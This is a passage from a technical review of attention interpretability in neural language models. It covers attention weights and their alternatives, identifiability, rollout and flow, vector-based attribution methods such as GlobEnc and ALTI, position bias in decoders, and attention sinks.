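Each word therefore contributes a single number, as in the example. The average IMDB film review has 179 words, so two equations constrain 179 weights, which leaves at least 177 independent ways to change them. For this reason, Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that the search succeeded. They noted that the predictions hardest to preserve under shuffling were answers to questions about CNN articles, where the output is much less restricted.

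The diabetes exception fits this account if the few informative tokens have extreme values that nothing else in the summary can replace. The film review is the opposite case. Its score of 0.01 is near the bottom of the range, so weights that fall mainly on "was" can reproduce it only if the vector at "was" signals a strongly negative review. The word alone doesn't, so the vector must carry information that the encoder brought in from elsewhere in the text.

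### When the vectors are nearly the same

The counting argument explains why an optimizer can find other weights that give the same prediction, but not why randomly shuffled weights also give it. A random shuffle isn't chosen to keep the weighted average of the vectors unchanged. But like erasing an item, it changes the average little if the vectors are nearly the same. If every vector lies within a distance r of their mean, reassigning the weights can move the average by at most 2r.

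Mohankumar and colleagues tested this explanation after finding that an LSTM's vectors for a text point in similar directions. They repeated the shuffling experiment on ordinary LSTMs and on two versions with more varied vectors. One was trained with a penalty for similar vectors. The other removed from each new vector the part pointing in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. On several datasets, shuffling barely changed the ordinary LSTM's output but substantially changed the output of both modified versions.

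The modified classifiers still reduce each text to a few numbers, so some other sets of weights would give exactly the same predictions. Yet their predictions now depend on where the weight goes. Exact alternatives exist for almost any attention layer with enough items relative to the dimensions of its output, whereas insensitivity to shuffling is a property of a particular trained network, and training can remove it.

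### Transformers and effective attention

In a transformer, each token's value vector usually has far fewer entries than the input has tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are generally not identifiable when the input has more than d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of entries in each value vector. In BERT, a transformer encoder from 2018, d is 64 for each head, so an input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change one position's weights without changing the head's output.

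The same limit holds for current language models, whose inputs are much longer. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, restated the result and pointed out that distinguishing all possible weightings of a million tokens would take vectors with about a million entries. They also tested one family of alternative weights by restricting each attention computation, during text generation, to the tokens with the largest weights. On a set of hard retrieval tasks, Qwen2.5-72B stayed within three points of its normal score when it used one token in 50, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 60 to 38. In the larger model, then, most tokens' weights could be set to zero with little loss in score. But these alternatives keep the most attended tokens, whereas Jain and Wallace's search moved the weight to other words. The experiment is mild evidence for attention,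 at least as a way of finding a set of tokens sufficient for the task.

Brunner and colleagues proposed a repair called effective attention. It splits the weights into a part that cancels in the values and a part that does not, and keeps only the latter:

effective attention = α − (projection of α onto the changes that cancel in the values)

When the values are 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for inputs shorter than 65 tokens. Beyond that length, the correlation between them falls as the input gets longer.

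Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared raw and effective attention in BERT models trained on five language tasks. On a paraphrase task, most positions attended to the same few tokens, usually separators, in 31.8 percent of raw attention maps but only 13.0 percent of effective ones. The words of a sentence attended to one another in 3.4 percent of raw maps and 25.5 percent of effective ones. Sun and Marasović recommended effective attention because, by construction, it is the part of attention that contributes to the output.

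That description is accurate, but it doesn't show which of the possible weightings the model used, because effective attention depends only on the values and the head's output. In the example, the third item gets the largest effective weight whether its actual weight was 0.2 or 0.5, because its value is the largest. Effective attention also depends on where we set zero for the values. If we subtract 2 from all three, the output falls from 2 to 0 and the effective attention becomes (0, 0, 0), even though a later layer could easily undo the subtraction.

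Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, removed this defect by also requiring the weights to sum to 1. Both weightings in the example then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), wherever we set zero. They also offered a proof that the resulting weights, like ordinary shares, are never negative, but the proof is wrong. With the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), their method gives about (0.83, 0.33, −0.16). Neither repair gives each item a share of the output, which is what a heatmap appears to show.

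### The objection that the weights are not free

Everything so far treats the weights as numbers we can set by hand, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this. A network computes its weights from the same vectors it then averages, and training adjusts the weights and vectors together. Jain and Wallace cut that connection and chose new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any single model would produce such weights across a whole dataset, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider the alternatives equally good explanations.

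The proof for transformers has the same gap. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) notes that Brunner and colleagues analysed only the averaging and left out the step that produces the weights, where the number of entries in each key vector matters. With the keys fixed, the only way to change a position's weights is to change its query. A query with 64 entries can't produce every possible set of weights over 512 tokens, so the head can't produce many of the alternative weights that would give the same output.

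Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention need only be one of several possible explanations, since the model used its actual attention weights even if others could have produced the same prediction. They added that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention normally varies, which makes it hard to know how extreme a divergence of 0.6 is.

### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to replace the hand-set weights, and ran them on LSTM classifiers for Jain and Wallace's binary tasks.

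Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needs attention at all by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On AG News, where the model separates business news from world news, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news tasks because attention "is not explanation if you don't need it".

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention normally varies. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they differed widely between models, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are weaker evidence against attention. But this variation also counts against attention, because if retraining gives much the same predictions with different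 weights, part of any one heatmap is an accident of the starting values.

The remaining two tests belong together. In one, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from an LSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should be no help to another model. In the other test, they trained an adversary, a complete LSTM model that learns to match the original model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, its training minimized

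TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(adversary's weights ‖ original weights)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. The table gives the best F1 among adversaries whose weights diverged from the original by more than 0.4 on average.

| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in predictions (TVD) | Divergence of weights (JSD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
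| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The objection that attention weights can't be set freely doesn't apply to these adversaries, because each one computes its own weights for every text. On IMDB, a model trained only to imitate the original, and not to attend differently, still differed from it by 0.011, so attending differently added only about 0.003 of the 0.014 in the table.

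How much an adversary can change the attention weights without hurting performance depends on the task. On IMDB, stronger pressure to diverge raised the divergence to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but found that setting weights separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how easy it is.

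They then used the adversaries' weights to guide the word-level network. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those from other weights.

| Weights imposed on the word-level network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
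| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, even though the IMDB adversary that supplied them had an F1 of 0.905. (The anemia adversary diverged less from the original model than the others did, which may be why its weights still worked.)

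This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention to informative words, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM's own predictions depend on. The adversary can attend to an uninformative word because its encoder has carried the needed information to that position, but a network that processes words separately wouldn't have that information there. The test therefore shows that the adversary's heatmap would mislead someone who reads it as a list of important words. The adversary's predictions may still come entirely from the vectors it attends to, and the original LSTM's predictions may depend on words its heatmap doesn't highlight.

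### Accurate models with uninformative patterns

An adversary needs special training, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary training can also produce accurate transformers with very different attention patterns. The paper used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a program would normally keep a stack of the brackets that are still open and close the latest one. We would therefore hope to find that each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

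Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate these languages with uniform attention, in which every position draws equally on all the positions so far. If the first layer represents each bracket's type and nesting depth, the second can give an opening bracket and its partner contributions that add up to zero. Completed pairs then drop out of the average, and a feed-forward network can use what remains to determine which bracket to close next. The heatmap would be uniform grey for every input, even though the model performs the task perfectly.

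Wen and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The researchers compared models from 40 random starting points by summing the squared differences between their attention matrices on one 16-bracket prefix. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it gave only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. How much the attention patterns vary thus depends on how much freedom the rest of the network has.

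Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, reached a similar conclusion for classification tasks where the label depends on only a small segment of the input. Training sometimes produced accurate models whose attention did not reveal that segment, and methods that encourage sparse attention helped.

The Dyck result is mainly evidence against inferring a model's algorithm from its attention pattern. The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack, but a model can perform well without attending as if it used one. The result does not show that one trained transformer could adopt another's attention pattern without changing its predictions, because each model's feed-forward layers were trained together with its own attention. The models also did not compute quite the same function. Their accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets,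 and it improved when Wen and colleagues trained them to let matching pairs cancel.

### One input or every input

Fewer alternatives remain when they must give the same predictions on every possible input. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied networks made only of softmax attention, with one head per layer and no mask, feed-forward layers or residual stream. For almost all parameter settings, such a network's outputs over all inputs determine the rule each layer uses to score pairs of tokens. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that parallel heads with different scoring rules can't cancel one another out across all inputs. So a head's weights on one text may have many substitutes even when no other scoring rule would give the same outputs on every input.

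This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that the weights belong to a system and we should not vary them in isolation. The result is of limited practical use, however, because each layer in Konda's networks makes the tokens' vectors more alike, so later layers have less and less effect on the output. If the vectors differ from their mean by a small amount ε, the first four layers shift that mean by amounts proportional to ε², ε⁶, ε¹⁸ and ε⁵⁴. For ε = 0.1, the third layer's effect is around 10⁻¹⁸, too small to measure in practice. Konda's theorem is compatible with the Dyck result because the bracket models have feed-forward layers and need to agree only on valid bracket sequences.

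### Which kind of explanation is at stake

The existence of alternative weights doesn't invalidate an explanation that only has to describe the computation that took place. A head with the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) still gave the second item a weight of 0.6, even though (0.5, 0, 0.5) would have produced the same output.

Naim and Asher require more of a faithful explanation. It must support the counterfactual that if the attention had been different, the prediction would have been different too. Jain and Wallace's experiments refute this counterfactual for many texts. Their shuffling experiment is stronger evidence against it than their optimized search, because an optimizer will nearly always find some special combination of weights that leaves the output unchanged. If most random rearrangements also leave it unchanged, the prediction is insensitive to where the attention goes. Naim and Asher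 allow that this insensitivity can be harmless in text classification, where the evidence for a label is often redundant.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-level test instead measures whether attention picks out words that are informative about the label. It often does, which makes heatmaps useful for studying a dataset and helps explain why people find them convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that for plausible explanations, it doesn't matter whether other explanations exist, and the proper test is to ask people. Mohankumar and colleagues had annotators compare heatmaps from the ordinary LSTM and the version trained to produce varied vectors. The annotators preferred the latter for 72.3 percent of Yelp reviews and 88.4 percent of question pairs. In that case, the model whose attention mattered more to its predictions also had the more plausible heatmaps, but this won't necessarily be true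 of other models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted the demand for uniqueness. They agreed that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention alone does not show how the model's inputs lead to its outputs. They also said their adversarial models should be a caution to anyone looking for one true explanation.

Requiring explanations to be unique would also rule out many that don't rely on attention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found several circuits (sets of components that reproduce the behaviour) for the same network and several algorithms that matched its internal workings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique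 and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

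## Can attention in deep layers be traced back to the input?

Unlike the classifiers in the 2019 tests, a transformer has many layers of attention. After the first layer, the weights apply to representations that already mix information from several tokens, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 20 may have little to do with the input word at that position. To trace the weight back to the input, we need to know how much each input token contributed to the representation at position 5.

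### How much the tokens mix

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens, using 408 inputs from a paraphrase dataset. For each internal vector, they computed the gradient with respect to every input embedding, then divided the size of each gradient by the sum of the sizes to get each input token's share. After the first of BERT's 12 layers, the input token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6 percent. This fell to 14.4 percent after six layers and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30 percent of positions.

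The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so each token would contribute less than 2 percent if mixing were even. The original token contributes more than that, and it can usually still be identified. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the closest embedding in the same input. This recovered the right token 93 percent of the time. The word under a patch of a deep layer's heatmap is therefore a fair label for that position, but most of the information there may come from other tokens.

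### Rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to convert attention weights on deep positions into weights on input tokens. Both need only the attention weights, which are averaged over the heads in each layer to form a matrix W. Row i of W lists the weights that position i puts on every position.

W alone leaves out the residual connection, which carries each position's existing vector forward. Abnar and Zuidema represented the kept part by the identity matrix I, which sends each position entirely to itself, and gave both parts equal shares:

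A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of a token reaches a deep position, we multiply the proportions along each path between them and add up the paths. Multiplying the matrices does exactly this:

rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A₁

The smallest useful case has two tokens and two layers.

| Layer and position | Attention weights (row of W) | With the residual connection (row of A) |
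| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, position 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Layer 1, position 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Layer 2, position 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Layer 2, position 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |

For the first position in layer 2, rollout gives 0.95 × (0.75, 0.25) + 0.05 × (0.1, 0.9), or about (0.72, 0.28). A heatmap of layer 2 would show 0.9 and 0.1. The second token's share is nearly three times as large under rollout as in the heatmap because most of that share reached the first position in layer 1.

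The split depends heavily on how much of each vector the residual connection carries. If we drop the connection and multiply the W matrices alone, the split is (0.47, 0.53), and the second token gets the larger share. If the connection carries nine tenths of each vector, the split is (0.94, 0.06).

### Flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the deep position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path can carry as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas in rollout each additional step reduces the amount.

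In the example, the first token can reach the top of position 1 by two routes. The route through position 1 carries 0.75 (the smaller of 0.95 and 0.75), and the route through position 2 carries 0.05, so the token's flow is 0.80. The second token's flow is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The two scores sum to more than 1 because each token's flow is computed separately, using the full capacity of every connection.

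Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put the computation on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

Sending flow to all the input tokens at once would save work, but their scores would no longer be well defined. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that many flows can reach the same maximum total while dividing it differently among the tokens. They add a penalty that grows as the flow in any pipe nears zero or the pipe's capacity, which leaves a single best solution.

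### Tests on verb number and sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task with a known answer. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. It should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained a transformer encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. The model made its prediction from the final vector of an extra token, called CLS, so they traced the attention of that position.

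They compared the resulting scores with blank-out, a version of leave-one-out that replaces each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word. The table gives the Spearman correlation, averaged over 2,000 test sentences. Spearman correlation is another measure of agreement between rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
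| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, tracing the attention weights back to the input raised the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. The correlation with gradients rose from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. These results support the explanation that mixing makes attention weights in deep layers misleading.

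The table also shows that raw attention in layer 1, where the weights still fall on single tokens, reached 0.69, so rollout through six layers did hardly better than the first layer alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rollout extracts much from the deeper layers. On a different task, though, the first layer might be uninformative, and nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

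The gains largely disappeared on a sentiment task. Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT to compare the three scores with gradients on 100 sentences from film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later ran a larger erasure test on encoder models for five classification datasets. They masked from 10 to 90 percent of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. On Yelp reviews, masking by rollout scores lowered the probability by 0.260, compared with 0.383 for raw attention. Their version of flow beat raw attention on four datasets, though usually by a small margin. So rollout can make a heatmap less faithful, and the verb-number result was probably favourable to it.

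### What rollout and flow leave out

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods involve many simplifying assumptions. In effect, they treat a transformer as if:

- every head in a layer mattered equally
- the residual connection supplied half of every vector, in every layer
- all value vectors had the same effect, although their lengths differ widely
- feed-forward layers passed information on unchanged
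- contributions could only add up, since no entry of A is negative.

The last simplification matters for models like the bracket-matching transformers of Wen and colleagues. In these models, a completed pair of brackets can cancel out of the average, but rollout would still give both brackets a positive share.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the balance between mixing and preserving in 32 models of the BERT family. Attention mixed in far less from other positions than the half share assumed in rollout, and each vector mostly preserved its own content. This is compatible with the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues found, because a small amount of mixing per layer accumulates over 12 layers.

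### Tracing vectors instead of weights

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the matrices. A layer's attention output is a sum of vectors, one from each position, so they used each vector's length as that position's contribution. They included the residual connection at its actual size and both of the layer's normalization steps, which rescale the vectors. They left out the direct effect of the feed-forward part because it is nonlinear and doesn't split into such a sum.

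They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with gradient times input for BERT models trained on three tasks. Every row uses rollout to combine the layers.

| What rollout multiplies | Sentiment (SST-2) | Sentence implication (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights, half share for the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
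| Attention weights, measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured share | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Same, with the first normalization only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The original form of rollout ranked the words of review sentences slightly worse than chance by this measure. Correcting the residual share helped on all three tasks, and replacing weights with vector lengths helped more. Multiplying across layers was also necessary, because GlobEnc's scores for the last layer alone reached only 0.41 on SST-2.

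The row with one normalization shows that a partial correction can make the scores useless, even though it accounts for more of the layer. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalization steps have extreme weights in the same few vector entries, but with opposite effects, so they largely cancel each other out. Including only the first step leaves its effect in the scores without the second to offset it.

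All these figures measure agreement with gradients, which invites Bastings and Filippova's question of why one wouldn't simply use the gradients. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, offered a partial answer with a method called ALTI. They argued that the length of a vector is a poor measure of its contribution because it ignores direction. ALTI instead scores a position by how close its vector lies to the sum of them all:

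contribution of j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tⱼ‖), divided by the total over all positions

Here tⱼ is the vector from position j, y is the output of the attention block, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three positions supply (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The output is (4, 0). By length, they contribute 40, 30 and 30 percent, but ALTI gives the first position everything, since the other two cancel. (If we erased only one of those two, though, the output would change a good deal, so a score of zero doesn't mean a position is dispensable.)

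Ferrando and colleagues judged the methods by erasing the top-scoring tokens, up to half the text, and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall is better. They also measured the fall when they kept only those tokens, in which case a smaller one is better. The table gives results for BERT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

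| Method | SST-2, top tokens removed | SST-2, only top tokens kept | IMDB, top tokens removed | Verb number, top tokens removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Size of gradient | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

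Rollout came last in every column, including on the kind of task Abnar and Zuidema had used to support it. GlobEnc closed much of the gap, and ALTI beat the gradient methods, so tracing contributions through the layers can identify important words that gradients miss.

Unlike gradients, ALTI stops at the last layer's vectors, before the classifier, so its scores are the same for every class. The scores also don't separate evidence for the verdict from evidence against it, a limitation they share with attention weights. *DecompX* (2023) includes the steps ALTI leaves out by carrying a separate vector for each input token through every layer, including the feed-forward parts, and through the classifier. It did better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests.

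Deep attention can therefore be traced back to the input fairly well in encoder models, but the attention weights shown in a heatmap are not enough on their own. All these methods combine the weights with the vectors, the residual stream and the normalization.

### Filtering attention maps in image models

Some researchers have tried to improve rollout while still using only the weights. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, worked with vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them like tokens. Rollout maps of pictures tend to be noisy, with faint weight all over the background. Ayyar and colleagues suspected that averaging the heads blurs the few informative ones, so they proposed this procedure, which they call RFEM:

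1. Run rollout separately for each head number, multiplying head 1's matrices across all the layers, then head 2's, and so on.
2. In each resulting map, set every value at or above the mean plus K standard deviations to 1, and the rest to 0.
3. Add up the maps, weighting each by its largest value before the filtering.

The method was tested on a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, using photographs of Mexican buildings (MexCulture) and everyday scenes (SALICON). Both datasets record where people looked, by eye tracking or mouse pointing.

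| Measure | Rollout | RFEM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MexCulture, correlation with human gaze | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| SALICON, correlation with human attention | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| MexCulture, score as top pixels are deleted (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| SALICON, score as top pixels are deleted (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.323 |

The filter takes only slightly longer than rollout, at 0.012 seconds per image compared with 0.011. A variant that multiplies the weights by gradients did better on most measures. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, RFEM beat rollout in a deletion test but scored lower than AttnLRP (8.05 against 8.69), which passes relevance backwards through the whole network.

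Most of the improvement is in agreement with human gaze, which Ayyar and colleagues think should take precedence over other criteria. Agreement with gaze is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a model can classify a building by a patch of sky that nobody looks at. Results on the deletion test, which bears on faithfulness, improved modestly on one dataset and negligibly on the other. The threshold also needs tuning, as results on MexCulture were best for K between about 0.5 and 1 and worse on either side.

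The first step also has a problem, because head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. Every head adds its output to the same residual stream, and every head in the next layer draws on all of it. Abnar and Zuidema had warned about this and suggested studying a single head by multiplying its matrix by an ordinary head-averaged rollout of the layers below. The paths in RFEM's maps don't correspond to routes that information takes, so any benefit probably comes from suppressing low values.

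### Decoder models and the first token

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from encoders, but most current language models are decoders. A decoder's mask stops each position from attending to later tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema expected both of their methods to favour early tokens in decoders. They recommended correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

A two-token example shows the bias. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row of A is (1, 0). If the second position always divides its attention equally between the two tokens, its row is (0.25, 0.75). Each further layer multiplies the second token's share by 0.75. After 12 layers the second token has 3 percent and the first has 97 percent, even though the second position attended equally to both in every layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that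 in networks made of masked attention, each position's context converges exponentially on the first token as depth grows, whatever the text is about.

Real decoders don't behave this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout with gradients in ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Averaged over many texts, the gradients showed that early and recent tokens typically influenced the next-word prediction more than those in the middle. Rollout without the residual connection assigned nearly all the influence to the start of the text, and giving that connection a half share hardly helped.

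They replaced the half share with one measured in each layer:

attention's share = (‖x′‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x′‖)

x is the residual stream before the attention layer, a is what attention adds, x′ is their sum, and ‖·‖ is a vector's size. If the sizes are 10 for x, 2 for a and 11 for x′, attention's share is 3/22, or about 0.14. With that share in every layer of the two-token example, the second token would keep 42 percent after 12 layers.

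Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the difference between two profiles as the average distance the influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance between rollout and the gradients was 0.62 without the residual connection, 0.60 with the half share and 0.09 with the measured share. The attention matrices were the same in all three versions, so the residual share accounts for the whole difference.

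This justifies using rollout to describe the effect of position, but not to explain a particular prediction. For the five models that encode position as a fixed penalty on distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from the attention scores, and the profiles still matched to within 0.15. A method can therefore predict how much the tenth token matters on average without any information about which word it is.

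## Why can a position receive much attention and contribute little?

A position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a position with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small. In most large language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. That token usually adds almost nothing to the head's output, even though it looks decisive in a heatmap of the attention weights.

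### Weight times value

The length of a position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times the length of its value vector. In the earlier example, three tokens had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose their value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Weight | Length of value | Length of contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| second | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
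| third | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The most attended token contributes least. (The last column uses unrounded weights.)

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this product to reanalyse BERT. They first multiplied each value by the head's output matrix, as the model does before adding it to the residual stream. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the lengths of the resulting vectors was 22 percent of their mean in an average head. For ordinary words, length had almost no relation to weight (Spearman correlation −0.06). But the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage tended to have shorter vectors when they received more weight (−0.69). Separators, commas and full stops had large weights and mostly small contributions.

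Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through their shorter vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried the measure on German-to-English translation, where human annotators had marked which words correspond. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the alignment error rate (0 is perfect) was 47.7 percent by weight and 41.4 percent by contribution. They also found that when the decoder is about to produce an English word, early layers attend to the German counterpart of the English word it has just taken in. Pairing the weights with the word taken in reduced the error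 rates to 29.8 percent by weight and 25.0 percent by contribution, compared with 28.4 percent for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Including value lengths reduced errors under both pairings, but changing the pairing reduced them more.

### How much comes from other positions

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the same team's 2021 follow-up, compared the length of the vector a position receives from other positions with the length of the part it keeps from its own vector. The table shows the average share from other positions in BERT-base, which varies with what the calculation includes.

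| Included in the calculation | Share from other positions |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights, with a half share for the residual connection (as in rollout) | 48.6% |
| Weights, vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% |

The residual connection accounts for most of the drop. It carries forward a much longer vector than the heads add, partly because the value and output matrices shrink the vectors that pass through them. This may be why researchers could replace the learned patterns of many heads with uniform ones and lose little accuracy.

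A short contribution can affect the output more than a long one, because length ignores both direction and later use. Suppose a classifier's score is the first entry of a vector, and two positions contribute (0, 5) and (1, 0) to it. The first contribution is five times as long but doesn't affect the score, while the second raises it by 1. A large length therefore doesn't show that a position mattered, though a near-zero length is good evidence that it added little through that head.

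### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from nearly every query but contributes little information. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to separator tokens. A typical input has two separators, which would together receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

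Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head's usual function doesn't apply. In one head, for instance, direct objects attended to their verbs, and most words other than nouns attended to a separator. The researchers doubted that separators were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because separators put over 90 percent of their attention on separators and so gathered little from the passage.

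"What Does BERT Look At?" reports that from layer 5 on, changing the attention weight on a separator token would hardly have changed BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explain why with their finding that the vectors these weights multiply are very short. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of the vector it multiplies and the gradient at the head's output, so a very short vector makes the gradient small.

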